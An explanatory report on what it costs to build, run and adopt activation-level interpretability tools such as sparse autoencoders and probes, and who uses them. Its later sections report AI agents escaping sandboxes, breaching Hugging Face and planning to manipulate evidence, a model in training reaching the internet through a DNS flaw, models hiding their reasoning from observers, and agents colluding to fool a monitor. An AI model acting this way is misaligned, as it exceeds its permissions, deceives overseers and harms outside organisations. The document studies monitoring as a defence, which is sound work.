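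Neurons can't replace dictionaries everywhere, because the entries of the residual stream have no particular reason to be meaningful and attention layers work in yet another way. Dan Balsam of Goodfire expects different parts of a model to need different tools, with something like block-sparse dictionaries for the residual stream and other methods for attention. He considers the layers that contain the neurons already fairly sparse and tractable.

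## What does it cost to build, run and maintain these tools?

Developers have to build an SAE, whereas neurons are already part of the model. Running the SAE adds computation and memory use to every request it covers, and the SAE may no longer fit the model after each change to it.

### Collecting activations

Training an SAE requires running the model on a large amount of text and saving its activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes doing this for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, which would have taken nearly a year at 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive speed.

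Goodfire modified its own copy of SGLang, one of the two leading open-source inference servers, to save activations as the model ran. An inference server is a program that runs a model for many requests at once, as fast as the hardware allows. The server copies each activation into spare memory on the chip running the model, which takes very little time. A separate process moves it to the computer's main memory, and another sorts the activations by document, compresses them and writes them to disk, so the model never has to wait for the disk.

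A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second this way, so ten machines would need about six hours. That is 480 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,400 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. This estimate leaves out failed runs and the salaries of the engineers who modified the server.

Storage is a bigger problem. The space needed is

tokens × width × bytes per number × layers

where width is the length of each activation. A billion tokens at width 8,192 and two bytes per number take 16.4 terabytes for one layer. All 80 layers of a model like Llama 3.3 70B would take 1.3 petabytes. Goodfire's 3 billion tokens took about 33 terabytes after compression.

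Storing activations usually costs less than regenerating them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Gemma Scope* that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They wanted to train several SAEs on the same activations with different sparsity settings, which makes storage especially worthwhile. A developer who already knew the right settings could train on the activations as the model produced them and store almost nothing.

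### One SAE or hundreds

For a large model, training a modest SAE takes much less computing than running the model to collect the SAE's training data. A 70-billion-parameter model performs about 140 billion operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. An SAE with 65,536 latents at width 8,192 has about 1.07 billion weights in its encoder and decoder. Training it takes about six operations per weight, or 6.4 billion per token, so running the model takes more than 20 times as much computing. With a million latents, the two amounts are much closer.

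Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's older TPU v3 chips took 45 milliseconds to train an SAE with 131,000 latents on a batch of 4,096 activations. At that speed, training on 8 billion activations takes about a day. This also requires fast disks, since training a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B meant reading more than a gibibyte of data per second.

The large published figures for compute and storage are for whole suites of SAEs. Gemma Scope's main release has over 400 SAEs, covering every layer of two models and selected layers of a third. It used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of storage. For its successor, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes and trained over a trillion parameters in total.

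Google trained so many because researchers might want to study any part of the model. A company with one monitor may need only one layer, as Rakuten does, so the cost of a suite is a poor guide to the cost of adoption. The company would still have to try several layers and dictionary sizes to find a good combination.

Smaller teams also build SAE suites, but with less coverage. He et al. used 14 GPUs to train SAEs for every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they covered only the first nine layers. They don't say whether cost was the reason, but they describe training a comprehensive suite as highly resource-intensive.

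Tools that span several layers are much more expensive. In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's latents help reconstruct the output of that layer and every later one, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. An 80-layer model would need 3,240 sets of decoder weights, compared with 80 for separate single-layer tools. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trained these transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, even with software that avoids much of the extra calculation.

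Automatic labelling is cheap by comparison. Paulo and colleagues estimate that it costs around $200 per million latents. Checking the important labels costs more, because a person has to read examples and test paraphrases.

### Operations per token

Running a finished SAE is cheaper than training it, partly because a monitor needs only the encoder. The table shows the cost for one layer of the same 70-billion-parameter model.

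| Tool | Weights | Operations per token | Share of the model's own operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8,192 | 16,000 | 0.00001% |
| 128 chosen latents, ReLU or JumpReLU | 1 million | 2.1 million | 0.0015% |
| Full encoder, 65,536 latents | 537 million | 1.07 billion | 0.8% |
| Full encoder, about a million latents | 8.6 billion | 17.2 billion | 12% |

The second row is possible because each latent in a ReLU encoder depends only on the activation and on its own weights and offset. A monitor that uses 128 latents therefore needs only those 128 rows of the encoder. The same is true of JumpReLU, in which each latent also has its own threshold.

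A TopK encoder doesn't allow this shortcut. Suppose k is 2 and the latent of interest has a value of 3 before the selection step. If the two highest values among the other latents are 5 and 4, the encoder sets the latent of interest to zero. If they are 2 and 1, it stays at 3. The monitor therefore has to run the full encoder even to get the value of one latent. An engineer could replace the selection step with a fixed threshold, but that changes when latents fire and would require new tests. JumpReLU is therefore the safer choice for anyone who expects to monitor only a few latents.

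In a monitor like Rakuten's, the sidecar model takes far more compute than the SAE. Running all of Llama 3.1 8B as the sidecar takes about 16 billion operations per token, while the SAE's encoder, with 32,768 latents, takes 0.27 billion. The sidecar could stop at layer 12, where the SAE reads activations, but it would still use most of the compute.

### Speed and memory in practice

Operation counts leave out memory and the disruption to a carefully optimised server. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, measured both using a system they built to run interpretability tools inside vLLM, the other leading open-source server. An SAE on one layer increased the average time between output tokens by 2.6 to 9.1%, depending on the model. SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5 to 42.8% and reduced total throughput by up to 30%. Probes and steering vectors had a much smaller effect, reducing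 throughput by an average of about 2%.

Memory was a large part of the problem. A server stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens of every request in progress in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. SAEs take up memory that this cache could otherwise use. In one test with Llama 3.1 70B on four GPUs, five SAEs took up 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU, and the server could handle about 35 long requests at once, compared with about 50 without the SAEs.

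To separate the effects of computation and memory use, Blum and colleagues first switched off the SAEs' calculations and later freed their memory. The rate of completed requests rose by 12% after the first step and by another 20% after the second. The test used prompts and answers of 6,000 tokens each to put the cache under pressure, so freeing memory would help less with short chats.

These are good results from a system designed for speed. Steering a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B increased the time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, two popular research tools, but by only 1.2% with OrigaMI. A team that moves its research code straight into production could easily conclude that steering is too slow, when most of the delay comes from the software.

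### What fast servers make difficult

The research tools are slow mainly because they interfere with CUDA graphs, which let a server record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it for each new token without waiting for instructions from the main processor. Ordinary monitoring code runs on the main processor, so it breaks this sequence. Blum and colleagues avoid the problem by compiling each tool into the recorded sequence.

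Large models also run on several GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights. Partway through a layer, no single GPU has the complete activation. Goodfire read the full residual stream at the end of the layer, after the GPUs had combined their results. To read it earlier, Goodfire would have had to collect and add the pieces itself.

Servers batch requests to keep the GPUs busy, joining tokens from different users into one long list, so a monitor has to track which activations belong to which user. If three requests have 5, 2 and 4 tokens, the seventh activation in the list belongs to the second user, and a monitor that misassigns it could flag the wrong person. Long prompts also arrive in pieces, which the monitor has to reassemble. A user of SGLang reported a bug of this kind after requesting activations for four prompts and getting one for the first prompt, three for the second and none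 for the others.

A model uses GPUs more efficiently when reading a prompt than when generating an answer, because it processes many prompt tokens at once but generates the answer one token at a time. Goodfire collected activations only in the reading phase, using answers the model had already written, so it could do without CUDA graphs. A live monitor of answers can't do the same because it has to run at every generation step. When many prompts start with the same text, servers also reuse stored results instead of processing those tokens again, so a monitor can't read their activations unless the server has saved them too.

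Even finding the residual stream can be tricky. According to *VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, vLLM keeps it as two lists of numbers, and steering code has to work on their sum. Code that read only one would run without an error but give the SAE the wrong input.

Many operators also quantise their models, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The rounding slightly changes the activations, so an SAE trained on the full-precision model receives input that differs slightly from its training data. A developer can avoid the mismatch by training the SAE on activations from the quantised version that will serve users.

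### vLLM and SGLang in 2026

Reading activations became much easier in 2026. On 6 March, a vLLM maintainer noted in reply to an earlier proposal by Xingyu Liu that the server now supported extracting them. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* explains that the server can save activations from chosen layers while the model runs, and lists uses such as offline analysis and training smaller models. vLLM manages this data the same way as its KV cache, so the feature works with stored prompts and with prompts that arrive in pieces.

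The feature writes activations to files, which suits data collection better than monitoring that has to stop an answer in time. It can't steer the model because it doesn't change activations. DMI's *Beyond Hidden States*, written by the makers of a competing tool, calls it a real step forward but argues that researchers need access to more kinds of internal data.

Steering a model in vLLM still requires an add-on. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes an open-source IBM plug-in that can read and change a model's internal states. *vLLM-Lens* supports probes and steering on models spread across many GPUs. In its developers' tests on a single GPU, it ran 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives, though they say it is less flexible than NNsight or TransformerLens.

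SGLang lets operators attach their own code to chosen parts of a model when the server starts. SGLang's *Model Hooks* recommends this for debugging and for logging or exporting activations. Goodfire needed more than SGLang offered, so it maintained a modified copy, which someone has to update whenever SGLang changes.

None of this is a finished product for running SAEs in production. OrigaMI comes closest, because it can switch tools on and off for individual requests. But Blum and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the strict memory separation between tools that a production system would need.

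### Fine-tuning and compression

An SAE is trained on one layer of one version of a model. Developers often fine-tune a model after training it, and there is fairly encouraging evidence that an SAE still works afterward. A common test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model predicts text. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) ran this test with an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The loss rose by 0.863 in the base model and by 0.886 in the chat version, so the SAE worked almost as well on the chat version. However, the test used ordinary web text rather than the chats that a chatbot monitor would have to handle.

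The choice of layer matters too. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared SAEs trained on the base and fine-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which doesn't generate text strictly from left to right. The two kinds of SAE had nearly identical effects when inserted into the fine-tuned model at all six layers tested except the deepest.

For Google's Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took each SAE trained on a base model and continued training it on real users' prompts and the chat model's answers, rather than rely on it transferring unchanged. They found this faster than training from scratch, and it made the two versions easy to compare.

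Such an update might not take much data. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) added a short final stage of 25 million tokens that trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions. Replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions then damaged its predictions 20 to 50% less. Storing activations for that many tokens would take only 0.4 terabytes per layer in a model of width 8,192. But Karvonen was improving SAEs for an unchanged model, and the SAEs' results on practical tasks were mixed.

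The clearest measurements for compressed models come from pruning, which sets some weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Google's published SAEs on pruned Gemma models. In Gemma 3 1B, the SAE failed to reconstruct 1.1% of the variance before pruning. Removing half the weights raised this to 2.4% with Wanda, a careful pruning method, and to 7.7% with a simpler method that removes the smallest weights. The paper concludes that developers who prune moderately with Wanda can keep using their existing SAEs.

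That may be too optimistic for a monitor. With the simpler method, the average number of active latents per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5, so a monitor could miss cases because its latents had stopped firing. Reconstruction scores are weak evidence of whether a monitor's particular latents still fire. Pruning is also only a rough guide to quantisation, which rounds weights instead of removing them.

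### A new model

A model trained from scratch needs a new SAE. Two models can behave alike while representing the same concept in different directions because, as Elhage and colleagues described, rotating the residual stream along with the weights that read from and write to it leaves a model's behavior unchanged. The new model may also have a different width, in which case the old encoder can't process its activations. Google trained a new suite of SAEs when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

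The table sets out what a developer would probably have to redo for an SAE monitor after each kind of change.

| Change | SAE | Labels | Classifier and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantising or pruning | Measure reconstruction on the compressed model | Check those in use | Retest, and adjust the threshold if needed |
| Fine-tuning | Test on real chats; continue training if it has got worse | Check those in use | Retest, and probably retrain |
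| New model | Train a new one | Start again | Train new ones |
| New SAE for the same model | Already replaced | Start again | Train new ones |

Retesting should cover paraphrases and every language that customers use. It should also include a large sample of harmless traffic, because even a small rise in the false positive rate can produce more alerts than reviewers can handle. A developer who steers the model also has to check again for side effects. For reasoning models, a test on answers alone could miss a failure in the reasoning. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* found that the mix of active features in DeepSeek R1 shifted strongly between the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer.

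A linear probe also needs retraining for a new model, but this takes far less data than retraining an SAE. A training set of 10,000 labelled messages, each 500 tokens long, would contain 5 million tokens, while Goodfire collected 600 times as many for its Kimi K2 Thinking SAE. An SAE monitor also needs the labelled messages to train its classifier, so replacing the model always costs more with an SAE than with a probe.

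A sidecar avoids most of this work. Rakuten can switch to a new answering model and keep the same monitor, because the sidecar's weights don't have to change.

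## Who is able to adopt them, and what reasons do they have?

Most uses of feature-level tools, unlike Rakuten's sidecar monitor, need the activations of the answering model itself. Only whoever runs that model can read them, so many companies that use AI cannot use the tools in these ways.

| Organisation | Activations it can read | What it could adopt | Staff it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Those of its own models, in training and in service | Monitoring, steering, training methods and pre-release checks | Interpretability researchers, server engineers, people to review flags |
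| Host of open-weight models | Those of every model it serves | Monitoring and steering, offered to customers | Server engineers, and someone to build and test a monitor for each model |
| Firm that runs an open-weight model itself | Those of its own copy | The same four uses as a developer, on a smaller budget | A machine learning engineer with labelled examples, or a supplier |
| Firm that only calls an API | None from the model that answers | A sidecar that reads the same text | The same as for running a model itself, because the sidecar is one |

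### Inside the large developers

Developers of closed models have the easiest access, and the largest already employ people who know how to use it. Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails to flag problems before an answer reaches the user. This makes it more likely that Anthropic's cascade is in routine use.

By October 2026 OpenAI was also using probes, but on its own agents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which activation probes look for suspicious patterns, reviewer models read the agent's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person should step in. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent, Codex. It looks for misbehaviour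 by the model, whereas the probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic look for misbehaviour by users. OpenAI's system counts as internal use of a feature-level tool in the loose sense.

OpenAI tested the system on records of the July 2026 attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, which would have been ample warning. But OpenAI built these safeguards knowing what had happened in the attack, and the result is for all the layers together, so the reviewer models might have raised the alarm without any probes.

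A real incident in September is better evidence that the system works, though again it isn't evidence that the probes work. A model in training used a DNS misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither result includes a false alarm rate.

Responsibility is simple in these companies because the same organisation trains the model, runs the monitor and answers for the result. The drawback is that outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what the activations showed.

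### Outsiders with borrowed access

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Goodfire, to assess its models from within the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training runs. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

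This gives a supplier an unusual chance to use its tools on a leading closed model, but it is less convincing as independent oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since finding and fixing faults for a developer is a different job from telling the public whether the developer's claims are true.

The other three organisations act more as assessors, but their access is limited. Apollo Research, for instance, will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees.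 OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the lab. By that standard, Goodfire's independence is also questionable, because Anthropic is one of its investors and OpenAI might buy it.

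### Hosts of open-weight models

A host such as Baseten runs models for other companies. Its servers compute the activations, so it could in principle offer a monitor to every customer at once. Baseten says it handles more than a billion requests a day (Silicon Valley Daily, *Baseten Reels In $1.5 Billion Series F*, 2026). A monitor that covered all of them with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about a million false flags a day.

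The host is badly placed to deal with those flags. A question about lethal doses is routine in a hospital but alarming on a homework site, and the customer knows which of these it runs. The sensible split is for the host to maintain the monitor and for the customer to set the threshold and handle the flags. They would also have to agree in advance who is responsible for a missed case.

Privacy terms make this harder. In November 2026, Baseten announced a service on Microsoft's Foundry platform that stores no prompts or responses. A monitor could still block a request as it arrived, but nobody could reread a flagged exchange unless the customer had kept a copy. In the announcement, Baseten promotes regional data zones and controls that let administrators restrict which models can be used. It doesn't mention activation monitors, which suggests that it doesn't see them as a major selling point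 to large companies.

Goodfire has tried to reach hosts directly, through a safety partnership with Baseten and Hugging Face in September 2026. Working with a host could solve a supplier's access problem for many customers at once, but the partnership isn't evidence that any of those customers use a monitor.

### Firms that run their own models

A firm that runs an open-weight model has full access to its activations and is fully responsible for how it uses them. The main obstacle is usually a shortage of skilled staff. Rakuten's monitor was hard to build even with Goodfire's specialists on the project. Mark Bissell told Latent Space that the way Japanese text splits into tokens caused many bugs. A firm without a supplier would need someone to extract activations from an inference server, someone to label examples, and time to retest after every change to the model.

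Many of these firms would find it more natural to train the behaviour they want into the model. Alice, a company that sells data for this purpose, describes two such projects using Nvidia's open Nemotron models. Inflection AI fine-tuned one to be less sycophantic and to avoid encouraging unhealthy attachment. The model's alignment score rose by 30%, and it refused unnecessarily in only 1.6% of cases. AI21 trained another to resist instructions that attackers hide in documents or web pages, and its resilience score rose by 41 points. These figures come from a vendor describing its own customers, but they show what a firm can buy without anyone looking inside the model. The result is also an ordinary model that needs no extra code to run.

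Monitors have a more basic limitation for developers who release open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the monitor. AE Studio (2026) promotes a method, developed with Anthropic, that trains a model to keep dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, in separate modules that the developer removes before release. The company says that in tests the knowledge stayed out even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. If that result holds in larger models, the method would offer protection even when the model is run without a monitor.

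### Firms that only call an API

Firms that only call an API can't steer the provider's model, run a probe on it or check its activations before adopting it. They can still apply feature-level tools to text by using a sidecar, as Rakuten does, but they can't use those tools to learn what the provider's model is doing.

API customers depend on what the provider shows them, and providers have reasons to show less. Rivals can train models on another model's written reasoning or on summaries of it. According to the Russian article *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026), some developers deliberately make these summaries less clear to prevent this. Instead of showing the reasoning, a provider could return a probe's score with each answer, which would reveal far less about it. But attackers who are customers could use the score to find which wording of a request looks most innocent.

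### What suppliers sell

Goodfire dominates the small market for tools that read activations, or at least most of what is publicly known about it. The company, a public benefit corporation, raised $7 million in 2024 and $50 million in April 2025 (Silicon Valley Daily, *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*, 2025). Anthropic took part in the April round, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability one of the best bets for making models understandable and steerable. A third round in February 2026 raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, bringing the total for the three rounds to $207 million. Goodfire then had just over 40 employees.

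OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with the company several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized that report in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which adds that Goodfire's management expected to create more value by staying independent and selling to several developers. It also puts Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire at only $1 million.

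An offer at four times the February valuation strongly suggests that a leading developer values this expertise. It is much weaker evidence that the tools are ready for ordinary companies, because OpenAI could have the researchers work on its own models even if no one else bought the product.

That product has changed several times. Ember let developers steer models. By February 2026 Goodfire was planning a "model design environment" for finding and retraining the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. Its current platform, Silico, monitors agents using small classifiers on a model's activations, according to Inc. Russia. Much of the company's work is also in science. It has studied models of DNA and other biological data with the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic, and it reports finding a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease in a model built by Prima Mente. Customers in this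 field look inside a model to learn something new about biology, rather than to prevent a chatbot from misbehaving.

Most of Goodfire's competitors in agent monitoring don't need activations. In February 2026, Apollo Research launched Watcher, a tool that checks the next action of a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, before the agent takes it. A fast filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised check, which can block the action or ask a person to approve it. This is a cascade like Anthropic's, but it reads the agent's proposed actions instead of its activations, so a firm that only calls an API can use it. Inc. Russia also lists Braintrust, LangChain and Judgment Labs, which have raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and counts 106 agent-monitoring companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Judged by the number of companies, the market strongly prefers monitors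 that don't need activations.

All of these suppliers benefit when customers worry about agents. Goodfire also benefits when they believe that watching an agent's behaviour isn't enough.

### What the 2026 incidents are evidence for

The summer's incidents gave Goodfire its best sales argument. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and Claude models had reached real organisations' systems from tests that Anthropic thought were sealed off. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, called such escapes a turning point for the industry.

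They are good evidence that companies need to watch their agents more closely, though it is less clear that this requires reading activations. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' own notes contained signs of deception, including plans to manipulate evidence. Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, told Inc. Russia that this kind of written reasoning is the most reliable warning sign, and compared it to malware that announces itself as malware. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison would rather rely on detailed logs of network activity, which he thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had monitored carefully enough. Avery Pennarun of the networking company Tailscale sees nothing fundamentally new in the problem and would control agents' access much as companies already control people's access.

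According to these accounts, the evidence was in plain text and network records, and a closer reading would probably have found it. The incidents alone are therefore a fairly weak argument for feature-level tools.

The case for activation monitors gets stronger if written reasoning becomes less informative, because they don't depend on what the model writes. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. Booth describes a wider trend in which models that suspect someone is watching write down less, and increasingly solve problems without writing out the steps. Willison warns that a model may also realise that a second model is checking its text and try to fool it, and he says agents have already worked together to mislead a monitor in this way. Activation monitors are less exposed to this danger.

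An activation signal is harder to fake than text, but training can still shift it so that a probe no longer detects it. A decline in monitorability matters most for long tasks in which an agent has room to plan, so a shop whose chatbot answers delivery questions has little reason to care how accurately the model's written reasoning reflects the way it reaches its answers.

### Why buyers hold back

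An output monitor works with any model, and many companies now use several models. Baseten claims in its funding announcement that leading makers of AI applications spend 30 to 50% of their model budgets on custom models. Suppose a firm uses two closed models and two open ones, and replaces each twice a year. A single output monitor can cover all four, with some retesting. Activation monitors can cover only the open models, and the firm has to train four new monitors every year.

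A buyer also has no agreed way to test an interpretability tool. Two vendors could each report high accuracy on their own data, but if they used different definitions of a harmful request and different mixtures of ordinary traffic, the figures would be little help in choosing between the tools. Even Goodfire's work for Rakuten is little help to other buyers without published error rates from live service. An output monitor also needs testing, but a buyer can at least read the text it flagged and see whether the flag made sense.

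The research record is another reason for caution. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that by 2024 and 2025, attempts to use maps of features for practical tasks such as lie detection had mostly failed to beat simpler methods, though it also describes the field as exciting again. A company that needs a monitor this quarter would still have good reason to start with the simpler methods.

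Evidence from buyers is mostly indirect. In Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, start-up founders interviewed in September 2026 treated the uproar over AI safety largely as a cybersecurity problem. Erik Bernhardsson of Modal said his company was using leading models to find weaknesses in its own systems, partly in place of outside consultants. Jean-Denis Greze of Town said that continuous security monitoring used to cost too much to be worthwhile but no longer does. Both were buying protection for their software, and neither mentioned wanting to know what happens inside a model. A few founders in one newsletter are not a representative sample, but their priorities fit with what investors have funded.

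Goodfire's staff describe different customers. Myra Deng told Latent Space that companies often customise a model and find that it has learned noise or hasn't properly learned the task, and that Goodfire was exploring very early partnerships on such problems with Rakuten and others. The need is plausible, because these companies have access to the weights and a fault they can't easily explain. Bissell acknowledged that little interpretability work had yet reached production. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Ho, lists broader benefits, including explaining decisions and complying with safety rules, though only compliance could force a reluctant company to buy.

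### Does any rule require it?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring these tools. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 13 will require such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, monitor how it works and stop it if necessary. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account when judging whether those people can interpret the output correctly.

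A company could try to meet these duties to explain and monitor in many ways. It could publish error rates for different groups of people, show the documents an answer relied on, log every action and give a trained employee the power to overrule the system. An SAE might help with some of this. But a list of active latents could make matters worse if the employee mistook a misleading label for the real reason behind a decision.

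The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers the largest developers more directly. Its examples of safety measures include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. Developers have considerable freedom to choose among measures, so one that signs the code can use probes or LLM judges.

In the United States, the government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a research programme on interpretability, led by the defence research agency DARPA. The programme could fund better tools, but the plan doesn't require companies to use them. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, the companies that signed committed to independent outside auditors. The accord's terms don't include interpretability, but it has already helped to get Goodfire's tools into a leading developer, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors.

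Lawsuits could have a similar effect. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A company facing such claims has reason to prove that it watches its models closely, but a court would presumably care more about whether the company caught the problem than about whether it used activations to do so.

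The most specific pledge is in Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which gives Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. This is one company's research target, with no penalty for missing it. It would also be hard to say whether Anthropic had met it, because nobody has a full list of a model's problems to compare with the ones detected.

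### Medicine as a regulated buyer

Medicine ought to be a promising market because mistakes can injure people, regulators expect evidence, and a doctor may reasonably ask why a system gave its advice. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that SAEs could reveal how a model reaches its conclusions and where it might fail, and that better interpretability of this kind may be essential for using language models safely in clinical work. Their paper is a proposal and does not report a hospital using SAEs.

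Companies that run their own models through a host could ask the host for activation monitors. Baseten, one such host, names Abridge, which makes medical documentation software, and the medical company OpenEvidence among its customers. A hospital that buys the finished product would have to rely on the supplier to ask.

Suppose an AI product that writes up medical consultations adds a drug that nobody mentioned. A probe for invented facts might flag the sentence as the model writes it. A second model could also compare the finished note with a recording of the conversation. Unlike the probe's score, this comparison would give a doctor a specific passage to check. If the hospital has a duty to monitor the product, either method could help meet it. The hospital would want to know how many invented drugs each method catches and how many correct sentences it flags.

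The probe would be more useful where there is nothing to check the output against, such as when a model suggests a diagnosis from a scan. The next step would be to look for what the model relied on, as Fel and colleagues did with chest drains, but a regulator would have good reason to ask for ordinary clinical evidence first.

The best-known medical work with these tools is further from patient care. Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic are studying models of DNA, whose outputs people can't read as they would a chatbot's answer. They hope to find new signs of disease and perhaps to help validate the models. A false lead wastes laboratory time, and researchers can test promising leads by experiment before they affect anyone's treatment.
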